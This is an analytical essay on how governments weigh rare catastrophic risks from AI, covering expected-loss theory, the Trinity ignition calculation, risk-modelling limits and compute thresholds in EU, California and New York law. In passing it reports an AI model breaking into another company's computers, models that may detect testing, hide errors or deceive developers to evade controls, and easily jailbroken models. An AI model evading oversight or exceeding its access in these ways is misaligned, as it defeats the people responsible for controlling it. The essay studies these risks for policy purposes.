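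Officials have good reasons to be wary of such a calculation. The eight million deaths are an average. In any actual year either nobody dies or everybody does, so a minister who paid for the policy could never show that it had worked. The result also depends on the assumed probability. If the true yearly chance is one in 100,000, the expected toll falls to 80,000. The minister could learn little about which figure is right from eighty years without a catastrophe, because such a run has a 92 percent chance of occurring under the higher risk and a 99.9 percent chance under the lower one. Opponents can also make their own estimates, such as how many patients would die if a restriction delayed new medicines.

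American agencies have often avoided calculating the benefits of preventing rare catastrophes. Phillips-Robins wrote in 2022 that no public cost-benefit assessment of a regulation had tried to put a value on preventing pandemics or controlling hostile AI, and that the Supreme Court had let agencies treat some small, uncertain risks as zero. He thinks agencies should make these estimates anyway, because an official who refuses to name a probability still has to choose a policy, and that choice assumes the risk is large or small. He also thinks a simple rule of avoiding the worst case wouldn't work, since it would forbid a drug that saves thousands of lives if there were a 0.001 percent chance that the trials had missed a serious defect.

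#### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a deeper problem with these sums. It involves "fat tails", which are distributions where extreme events are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Share prices are an example. Phillips-Robins calculates that if monthly changes in the S&P 500 followed a bell curve, the largest monthly rise in 150 years would have been around 16 percent, but it was actually 50.3 percent.

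In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that estimates of unprecedented disasters tend to have fat tails, because past experience provides little information about extremes. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5 percent and above 20°C at about 1 percent, and called the numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". His "dismal theorem" holds that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from such a danger is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that a society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk slightly.

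The expected loss from disasters can be infinite even when worse disasters are less likely. In a simple example, each disaster in an endless series is half as likely as the one before and leaves the world with half as much to consume. If each is one and a half times as bad as the last, it adds only three-quarters as much to the expected loss (0.5 × 1.5), and the total is finite. If each is three times as bad, it adds one and a half times as much (0.5 × 3), and the total grows without limit.

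The key condition is therefore a race between falling probability and rising harm. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, states it exactly for a simplified case. Let c be the amount that people have left to consume, and let the probability density at very low levels of c be proportional to c<sup>k</sup>, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Let α measure how steeply the harm rises as people approach having nothing. The size of the expected loss then depends on

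$$\int_0 c^{\,k+1-\alpha}\,dc$$

which is finite only if α is less than k + 2. With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5 the loss is finite, and with k = 1 and α = 3.5 it is infinite. A fat tail is not enough by itself. The harm must also grow fast enough, and it must have no upper limit.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, disputes the assumption that harm can be unlimited. He imagines that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If having nothing left to consume were infinitely bad, society should pay that sum even if the chance of impact were one in a number with a million zeros. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He adds that the theorem does not include policies. If no available policy could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice between policies. He also examined historical collapses in consumption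 and found that the tail of their distribution was not fat enough to produce an infinite loss.

Weitzman never proposed spending everything. His paper caps the harm by giving the survival of civilisation a very large but finite value, and shows that the result depends heavily on that value. In a later reply, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities. Nordhaus agrees that extreme events can matter enormously. The death of everyone now alive is a finite loss, so the theorem does not make the risk from AI infinitely important. But both economists accept that an analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes because they are unlikely may leave out most of the expected harm.

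#### Tiny probabilities and enormous claims

Even a finite loss can dominate a calculation if it is big enough. Before physicists built powerful particle accelerators, some scientists suggested there was a tiny chance that one would create a "strangelet", a clump of matter that could collapse the Earth into a hyperdense sphere. Posner's minimum estimate for the cost of human extinction is $600 trillion, and others go far higher. If the figure is high enough, the mere suggestion of a strangelet would justify banning accelerators. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", because anyone could demand any policy by describing a terrible enough alternative.

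The problem is hard to escape by logic alone. Almost everyone would prefer a 99.999 percent chance of saving a million people to the certainty of saving one. They would probably also accept a slightly smaller chance of saving many more people. If they keep making such trades, they end up preferring a minuscule chance of saving an astronomical number of people to the certainty of saving one. They can avoid this only by refusing one of the trades, and that refusal is hard to justify.

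Phillips-Robins argues that the more extravagant a claim is, the more officials should doubt the estimate behind it. In some mathematical models, the doubt grows so fast that a bigger promised benefit makes a policy less attractive. When a calculation relies on a tiny chance of a vast harm, he would have agencies support it with a plausible argument in words. For AI, they would have to explain how a system could escape human control and why the proposed limit would prevent it. The strangelet worry shows the problem with acting on any frightening number, but it doesn't justify treating a one-in-a-thousand chance like a one-in-a-trillion chance.

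### The search for dangerous asteroids

Governments have acted against at least one rare global catastrophe. In 1998 the American space agency, NASA, set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within a decade. In 2005 Congress told it to look for those at least 140 metres wide as well. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. No government had lost a city to an asteroid first, so governments can sometimes act without remembered victims. But progress was slow enough that Posner still counted asteroids among the ignored threats in 2004.

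The asteroid problem was unusually easy to act on. Scientists agreed about the mechanism, since a large rock at high speed does predictable damage, and craters on the Earth and Moon record earlier impacts. In 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter. Astronomers can also list the potentially dangerous objects, calculate where each will be for decades ahead and report what share they have found. Most turn out to be harmless for the foreseeable future, so the search itself reduces the worry.

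Nothing comparable exists for AI. Experts disagree about whether a loss of control could happen and, if so, how. The systems that might cause it do not exist yet, so nobody can list them, and companies keep building new ones.

Governments also found the asteroid search easy to support because telescopes are cheap by the standards of government spending, no industry had profits to protect by lobbying against it, and it restricted nobody. Strict limits on frontier AI could cost companies and their investors a great deal, and would require a government to give up some of the technology's benefits. The closest counterpart to the asteroid search in AI is public money for testing and monitoring models, which governments find much easier to support than a ban. The asteroid case is good evidence that governments will pay to look for an unprecedented danger, but weak evidence that they will stop a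 profitable activity because of one.

### Whether a catastrophe from AI is improbable

Much of this theory concerns events that are both unprecedented and unlikely. An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented, but many experts do not think it is especially unlikely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results within five years if current practices continue. However, the survey's threshold for catastrophe was low. A loss of more than $100 billion could qualify, and federal relief payments after Hurricane Katrina alone came to almost that much. Saeri and colleagues also cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent.

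A 3 percent risk spread evenly over a hundred years is about 1 in 3,300 a year. That is three times the yearly risk of death that British regulators consider unacceptable for a member of the public living near a nuclear plant. If figures of this size are even roughly right, which is open to serious doubt, Pascal's mugging is a poor objection to taking the risk seriously.

A higher probability of catastrophe would not end the neglect. Voters would still have no AI catastrophe to remember, and people who lose out under a limit would still notice the loss. But officials could no longer defend inaction by saying that the chance is too small to consider. They would have to argue that the estimates are wrong, that the proposed limits would not work, or that the benefits of AI are worth the danger. People who put the chance of catastrophe close to zero already argue that the estimates are wrong,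 and they do not think that governments that decline to act are neglecting anything.

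## Why the point of danger cannot be calculated in advance

Disputes over these estimates would be easier to settle if somebody could calculate the danger from AI, as physicists once did for another catastrophe that had never happened. During the Second World War, Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, reportedly calculated that a nuclear explosion might set off runaway fusion in the atmosphere. He took the worry to Hans Bethe and other colleagues, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. They worked through the physics and concluded that such a reaction could not happen, before the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945.

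### The calculation behind the Trinity test

Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide violently enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made some of the air fuse, and the energy heated the surrounding air enough to do the same, the reaction could spread around the planet. But very hot air also loses energy quickly, because its electrons give off radiation that escapes through the cooler air outside. The outcome depends on a ratio that the physicists called the safety factor:

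$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{rate at which hot air loses energy}}{\text{rate at which fusion adds energy}}$$

If it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. If it is below 1, the reaction grows.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the test, so their report may not match the wartime calculation exactly. They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Where they were unsure, they deliberately overestimated the danger, for example by assuming that every sufficiently violent collision ends in fusion. Even so, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature they considered. The safety factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures and fell to a minimum of about 1.6 at around a hundred billion degrees.

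No bomb could create the conditions in which the seemingly thin margin of 1.6 applied. Fusing nitrogen throws out fast particles that travel about 57 metres through air, so a smaller hot region would lose too much energy to its surroundings. The Trinity device released roughly a hundred-millionth of the energy needed to heat a ball of air that size. The 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, estimated that the bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres and found that another radiation effect would stop the reaction even then.

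The physicists only had to show that their bomb would fall far short of igniting the air, not find the exact point at which ignition would occur. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

The figure of "three in a million", often attached to this story, is less well sourced. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck about a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The number was therefore the highest risk he would accept, and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* presents it that way too. In 1975 a radiation physicist, Horace Dudley, cited it as though it were the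 estimated danger. Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The 1946 calculation supports Bethe's account better than Compton's, since it produced a safety margin rather than a probability.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Bethe's "impossible" holds only if his physics was right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that every calculated risk has this limitation. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. A safety report estimates the probability of X if A is true, but the public needs to know the probability of X overall:

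$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. It looks careful, so its readers give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, they still think catastrophe unlikely, and put that at one in a thousand too. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

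The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure of one in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. A lower reported figure would hardly change this. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a chance below 10<sup>-40</sup> that a particle collider would create a disastrous black hole. Using that figure in the formula instead of one in a billion still gives a risk of about one in a million.

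A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw in a scientific argument is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can enter in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, or in the arithmetic. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which was too low by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

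In 1954, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the Trinity device, expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The scientists understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Exaggerating every known danger, as the 1946 report did, does not protect against a process that is missing from the model.

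Physicists have also made a mistake in assessing whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. Before an American collider opened in 2000, a safety analysis put the risk that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that might do this, below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3 percent chance that it was wrong somewhere. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that survivors would observe this however dangerous such collisions were. When they corrected for it, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion, so the original conclusion still held.

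Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments for safety. If three arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and their failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. They credit a later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider with taking this approach, but they still thought the analysis was insufficient on its own.

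The formula raises tiny estimates of danger, because almost any fallback figure is higher than one in a billion, but it barely changes an estimate of 10 percent and lowers one of 99 percent. It is therefore not a general reason to fear things more. Nor is it a reason to avoid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, since no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster.

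### What is missing for AI

The Los Alamos physicists could divide energy lost by energy gained because both are measured in the same units. No comparable theory connects what an AI system can do to the harm that follows. For loss of control, the ratio would have to compare people's ability to stop a system with the system's ability to evade them, and nobody knows how to measure either. *We have no science of safe AI* (Janků, Reddel and colleagues) describes current safety work as engineering that fixes known problems rather than science that predicts new ones.

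People who doubt the danger complain about the same gap. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a textbook formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed. In a claim about extinction, the value exposed is clear enough, since it is all human lives, but the hazard is just "AI", which he considers much too imprecise.

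Nuclear engineers calculate the chance of a disaster that has never happened by combining the chances of smaller failures. They draw a "fault tree" that starts from an outcome such as a damaged reactor core and works back to the combinations of failed parts and human errors that could cause it. Those smaller failures happen often enough for engineers to count them. The American government's Reactor Safety Study applied the method on a large scale in 1975. The method works only if engineers can list in advance how a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI systems fit this assumption poorly because they work in open-ended settings, make decisions that people cannot easily inspect, and can fail while hiding the error.

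Testing does not make up for the missing theory. A test shows only what a model did on that occasion, and the same model might do more with better instructions, more time or extra tools. A successful attack proves that an ability exists, but a failed one proves little about the upper limit that a safety calculation needs. The calculation must also account for what *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls propensity, meaning how often and why a system uses such abilities against its developers' wishes.

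A model can pass every test and still be dangerous. If it gets through *n* independent trials without a dangerous act, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true rate of dangerous acts is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3 percent, or 3 million dangerous acts in a billion uses. This bound assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful for a model that can tell when it is being tested.

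Much of the danger also lies outside the model. The same advice about a virus does more harm in a country without vaccines than in one that has stockpiled them, and a flaw in software stops mattering once everyone has installed the fix. Janků and colleagues compare general-purpose AI to a pencil that could turn into a gun, which no theatre would let its owner bring in. The number of copies matters too. If each copy independently has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in a year, the chance that at least one of *N* copies does so is

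$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each copy of a model independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously, the risk of at least one such failure is 0.1 percent with a thousand copies and 63 percent with a million. Real copies are not independent. They share the same flaws and might fail all at once or not at all, which makes the risk harder to calculate. A danger threshold for AI therefore can't be a single number set by the model alone, because the risk also depends on how many copies are running.

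The Los Alamos team could also calculate the safety factor at temperatures that nobody had ever produced. AI developers can't extend their measurements to future models with the same confidence, because steady improvement in a basic skill can produce a sudden jump in what a system achieves. Imagine a task of 100 steps in which any mistake is fatal:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
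|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Testing only the complete task would show almost no progress and then a rapid rise. Measuring each step would give more warning, but testers would first have to work out which steps a dangerous task involves. Many real tasks can be completed despite some mistakes, so success at them would rise less suddenly.

Finally, an AI catastrophe has no base rate, or past frequency, from which to estimate its probability. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough probability for an event that has never occurred. After *n* years without one, the chance of it happening in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). For an AI catastrophe, that chance is 17 percent if the count starts with the release of ChatGPT four years ago, and about 1 percent if it starts with the first electronic computers some 80 years ago. Neither starting point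 is obviously right, so the result depends more on which one is chosen than on any fact about AI.

Smaller accidents could help a little to estimate the risk. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against lesser disasters of the same type, which happen more often. AI incidents such as OpenAI's in July 2026 are starting to provide such a record. Small and large floods differ mainly in the amount of water, but experts disagree about whether a brief, correctable escape and a permanent loss of control differ only in size.

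### Attempts to calculate anyway

In 2025 Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called on AI companies to calculate the danger of superintelligence, as Compton's colleagues had done for the bomb. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he wants each company to work out its "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of the system. He objected that companies currently rely on feeling good about their systems, and he hoped that a method shared by several companies would create political pressure. He and three students calculated the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90 percent.

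The name "Compton constant" can mislead, because Compton's number was the most risk he would accept, while Tegmark's is an estimate of how much risk there is. Tegmark's number would also vary with the model, its safeguards and the number of copies in use, so it would not be a constant. PC Gamer gives Compton's figure as one in three million, a ninth of the figure Buck reported.

The 90 percent figure needs the same treatment as the one-in-a-billion report. Suppose there is an even chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and that the risk would be 10 percent if so. The combined estimate is then 50 percent:

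$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

This figure is much lower than 90 percent and still alarming, but it was calculated from two guesses. Companies could guess too, and each would have an interest in a low answer. Asking them for a number doesn't give them a reliable way to calculate it. More than a year after the proposal, Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what good AI risk modelling involves, even though the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for companies to use "state of the art" methods.

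Their paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts and compares two leading proposals. One estimates risk from scenarios. The modeller traces a path to harm, such as a criminal group using AI to disable a hospital's computers, and estimates how likely and how severe the result would be. The weakness of this method is that multiplying the probabilities of the steps compounds the uncertainty in each. If a path has four steps, and experts can say only that each has a chance of between 1 and 10 percent, the combined chance is anywhere between one in 100 million and one in 10,000.

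The other proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each depends on the ones that lead to it. New evidence changes the probabilities throughout the diagram. Say experts think there is a 10 percent chance that a model can carry out a certain attack, and testers then try and fail to make it do so. If the testers would have missed a real ability half the time, the chance falls to

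$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 5.3\%$$

If the tests would have missed the danger nine times in ten, its estimated probability falls only to 9.1 percent. People using the network have to state how good their tests are, but they must get that figure from somewhere else. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting reliable figures from experts as one of the method's main limitations, along with the amount of computation that large networks need.

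A rough model can still help people choose between precautions. If a safeguard halves the chance of one necessary step, it halves the risk from that whole path, whatever the other probabilities are. Some researchers avoid exact figures. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others that sorts risks into bands and records the assumptions behind each. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends a narrower calculation, in which researchers estimate how likely each promising method of controlling AI is to work.

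The closest thing to the Trinity argument may be a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Janků and colleagues describe one version that begins by arguing that the system is unable to cause one. For a weak enough model, this resembles the hundred-million-fold shortfall at Trinity, because nobody needs to know where the danger starts if the system is nowhere near it. As abilities grow, developers have to argue instead that their controls would hold, and later that the system can be trusted. Those arguments are much harder to prove, and they matter most for the most worrying systems.

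### Whether policy should use extinction probabilities

People still estimate the probability of catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported one such estimate in September. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Tim Gowers (2026) writes that a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view in some circles. Governments have to decide whether to rely on such estimates at all.

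Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that they are too unreliable to inform policy. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that they can examine. Somebody's private hunch isn't one.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does. There are no past events similar enough to extinction by AI.
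3. A forecaster can also derive a probability from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for the path of an asteroid. No such theory exists for AI.
4. What remains is personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a person's judgement about such rare events is any good.
5. The judgements may also be biased upwards, for instance because people who already fear extinction are more likely to study it.
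6. Governments should therefore not base restrictions on these numbers, and should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

The second and third premises are hard to dispute, for the reasons already given. The fourth is less obvious, because some forecasters have excellent records. But errors about rare events barely affect the usual scores. A common score is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who said 1 percent scores 0.0001 and one who said 0.01 percent scores 0.00000001. These scores are practically the same, even though the first forecaster's risk estimate was a hundred times higher.

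On the question of bias, Benthall notes that the latest extinction warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, which gives companies an incentive to issue such warnings, but the warnings also invite regulation.

Forecasters can reply that they can break the question of extinction into nearer-term ones, such as whether a model will copy itself to another company's computers by a certain date, and see who predicts those correctly. They also argue that replacing numbers with words like "remote" or "serious" only hides disagreement, since two officials may use the same word for chances that differ a hundredfold. Both points are fair, but near-term tests help only if skill at predicting next year's incidents carries over to predicting extinction, which nobody has shown.

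Decision theorists dispute the conclusion more than the premises. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the *Challenger* space shuttle, which NASA launched in 1986 despite engineers' warnings that its seals might fail in the cold. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to cite either. Like Phillips-Robins, the paper argues that doing nothing is also a choice that depends on contested probabilities. It also rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply assumes that the claimed probabilities deserve some trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

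Gowers says he is far too uncertain to defend any position on the risk from advanced AI, yet he joined the advisory panel of a new institute that applies mathematics to AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives. He doesn't need to know the total risk for this calculation, only how much the work would reduce it. But the 0.1 figure is no better founded than the probabilities he declines to endorse. The calculation is a good enough reason for volunteers to spend their own time, but a weaker one for a government to restrict other people.

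Often a decision needs only a rough idea of the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger refuses, and would also refuse at half a percent or at 5 percent. The same idea gives a break-even point for policy. If a precaution costs C a year and removes a fraction r of the yearly risk of a loss L, it is worth its cost when the yearly probability exceeds

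$$p^* = \frac{C}{r \times L}$$

If eight billion lives are valued at $1 million each, a restriction that costs $100 billion a year and removes a fifth of the risk of human extinction breaks even when that risk is about 1 in 16,000 a year. A government confident that the risk is higher doesn't need to know whether it is ten or a thousand times higher to justify the restriction, but a government that thinks the risk might be one in a million would need a better estimate.

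Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to r. Nobody has measured how much a restriction would reduce the risk, and a bad one might increase it by pushing development towards less careful companies or countries. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, goes further and argues that some AI technologies don't pose "risks" in the usual sense, because neither the probability nor the size of the harm can be worked out. Fry still suggests regulating them, by combining several kinds of regulation that can respond as events unfold. Such rules need a measurable trigger, so laws and companies use substitutes for risk, such as training computation.

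Better estimates would not settle all of this dispute, because part of it is about which side has to justify its position. Narayanan and Kapoor place that burden on a government that wants to restrict people. Häggström's passengers would place it on the driver, who proposes to gamble with their lives and hasn't shown them that the car can make the jump.

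## The thresholds that laws and companies use instead

Nobody can calculate where the danger begins, so a legislature that wants a rule for dangerous models has to pick something officials can measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, compares this with rules in other fields. The Federal Reserve applies extra scrutiny to American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, though nobody believes a bank becomes dangerous at exactly that size. A threshold makes a single cut, even though most risks vary continuously. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and another uses 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The difference is 2 percent, but California's AI safety law covers only the second model, and treats it the same as one trained with fifty times as many operations.

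A regulator could base a threshold on the cost of building the model, its test results, its number of users, or a property of the company, such as revenue. Bommasani and colleagues would choose the measure to suit the rule's purpose, so a law against misuse would use tests for dangerous abilities. But test results are available only after a company has built the model, and user numbers only after it has released it. A company can estimate training computation before it starts, and the data centre's operator may be able to check the figure. This helps explain why lawmakers keep choosing computation, although it is a poor guide to harm.

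### Computation and revenue

| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and of others that the European Commission designates | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
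| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and revenue above $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a duty to register | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

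The European line works as a presumption. A company whose model crosses it can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can include a model below the line, for example because of its test results or because at least 10,000 businesses use it. A scientific panel can also raise an alert about a model below the line. The Act lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover if it refuses. This amounts to a power to block a model, but the Commission needs a reason specific to that model, and crossing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP isn't enough.

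California's law has no such power. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they deal with such risks and where they set their own capability thresholds. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, which matters because a model could do harm before its release.

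Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the company writes the terms and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small compared with the European maximum, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, observes that no Californian law sets a standard that a model must meet before release. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory independent checks and kill switches.

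Even the reporting duty has gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, a company has to report it only if the harm reaches the catastrophic scale, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On a plain reading, a model could break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, without its developer having to report it.

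New York nearly had a binding restriction. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul had made her signature conditional on changes, and in March 2026 she signed a rewrite without the prohibition. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists what else the legislature removed, including yearly independent audits and special protection for whistleblowers. The maximum fine for a repeat violation fell from $30 million to $3 million.

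What remains of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk (New York State Senate, 2026). Large developers must also register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. They do this by filing names and addresses and paying a fee, without having to show that their models are safe. New York's preparations have been modest. The new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026), and the attorney general announced an enforcement team in November (EconoTimes, 2026).

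The original New York prohibition counts against the claim that governments need a known danger threshold before they can restrict AI. Legislators based it on "unreasonable risk", a standard that courts could have interpreted case by case, but dropped the prohibition in negotiations. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the audits to months of talks with heavy industry influence. A defender of the claim could answer that the prohibition was easy to negotiate away because nobody could say which releases it would have stopped.

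Illinois restored the audits in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Leading developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Checking that a company follows its framework doesn't establish that the framework is strict enough.

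Bargaining also shaped the numbers in these laws. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53's supporters raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, to meet opponents' objections. The change may have been sensible, since it spared smaller firms a burden, but it was not based on any finding that companies become dangerous at $500 million in revenue.

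### How a dangerous model can fall below the line

Suppose that in 2026 a model needs 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training to become good at helping with some kind of attack. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same ability to a third each year. After *t* years the requirement is

$$C(t) = \frac{2 \times 10^{26}}{3^{\,t}}$$

| Year | Training needed for the same ability | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
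|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 7.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | No | No |

The 2029 model can do exactly what the 2026 model could, and more people can afford to build it. Threefold yearly progress is an assumption, but slower progress would only delay the problem. If the compute required halved each year, the model would drop below the European line in the fifth year instead of the third.

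More computation at the time of use has a similar effect. Imagine a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that finds a way into a certain computer system on 5 percent of its attempts. If somebody pays for 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training and later rounds of training, but not in those 50 attempts. Repeated attempts work well for hacking, where an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked. They would help much less with a biological weapon, since each failed attempt takes weeks of laboratory work.

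Developers can also train a small model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computation cost more than $5 million, even if they fell below the computation threshold. The March rewrite removed that clause.

Worrying models can fall below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October 2025 that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, although American government tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack or trick into ignoring their safety rules than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside analysts thought that only a few models anywhere had crossed the threshold at that time. Harmless models can also exceed it, because some kinds of model, such as those that produce video, need very different amounts of computation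 from those that produce text.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing can train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and still escape most of SB 53. It must publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against generic measures of company size, since DeepSeek had shown that a small firm can build a very influential model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions critics who fear that companies will stay just under one of the thresholds or reorganise to avoid it. The law blocks the most obvious way around the revenue threshold by counting the revenue of affiliated companies.

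Officials may also struggle to find out which companies have crossed a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI law in New York, under which companies decided for themselves whether the rules covered them, and very few complied.

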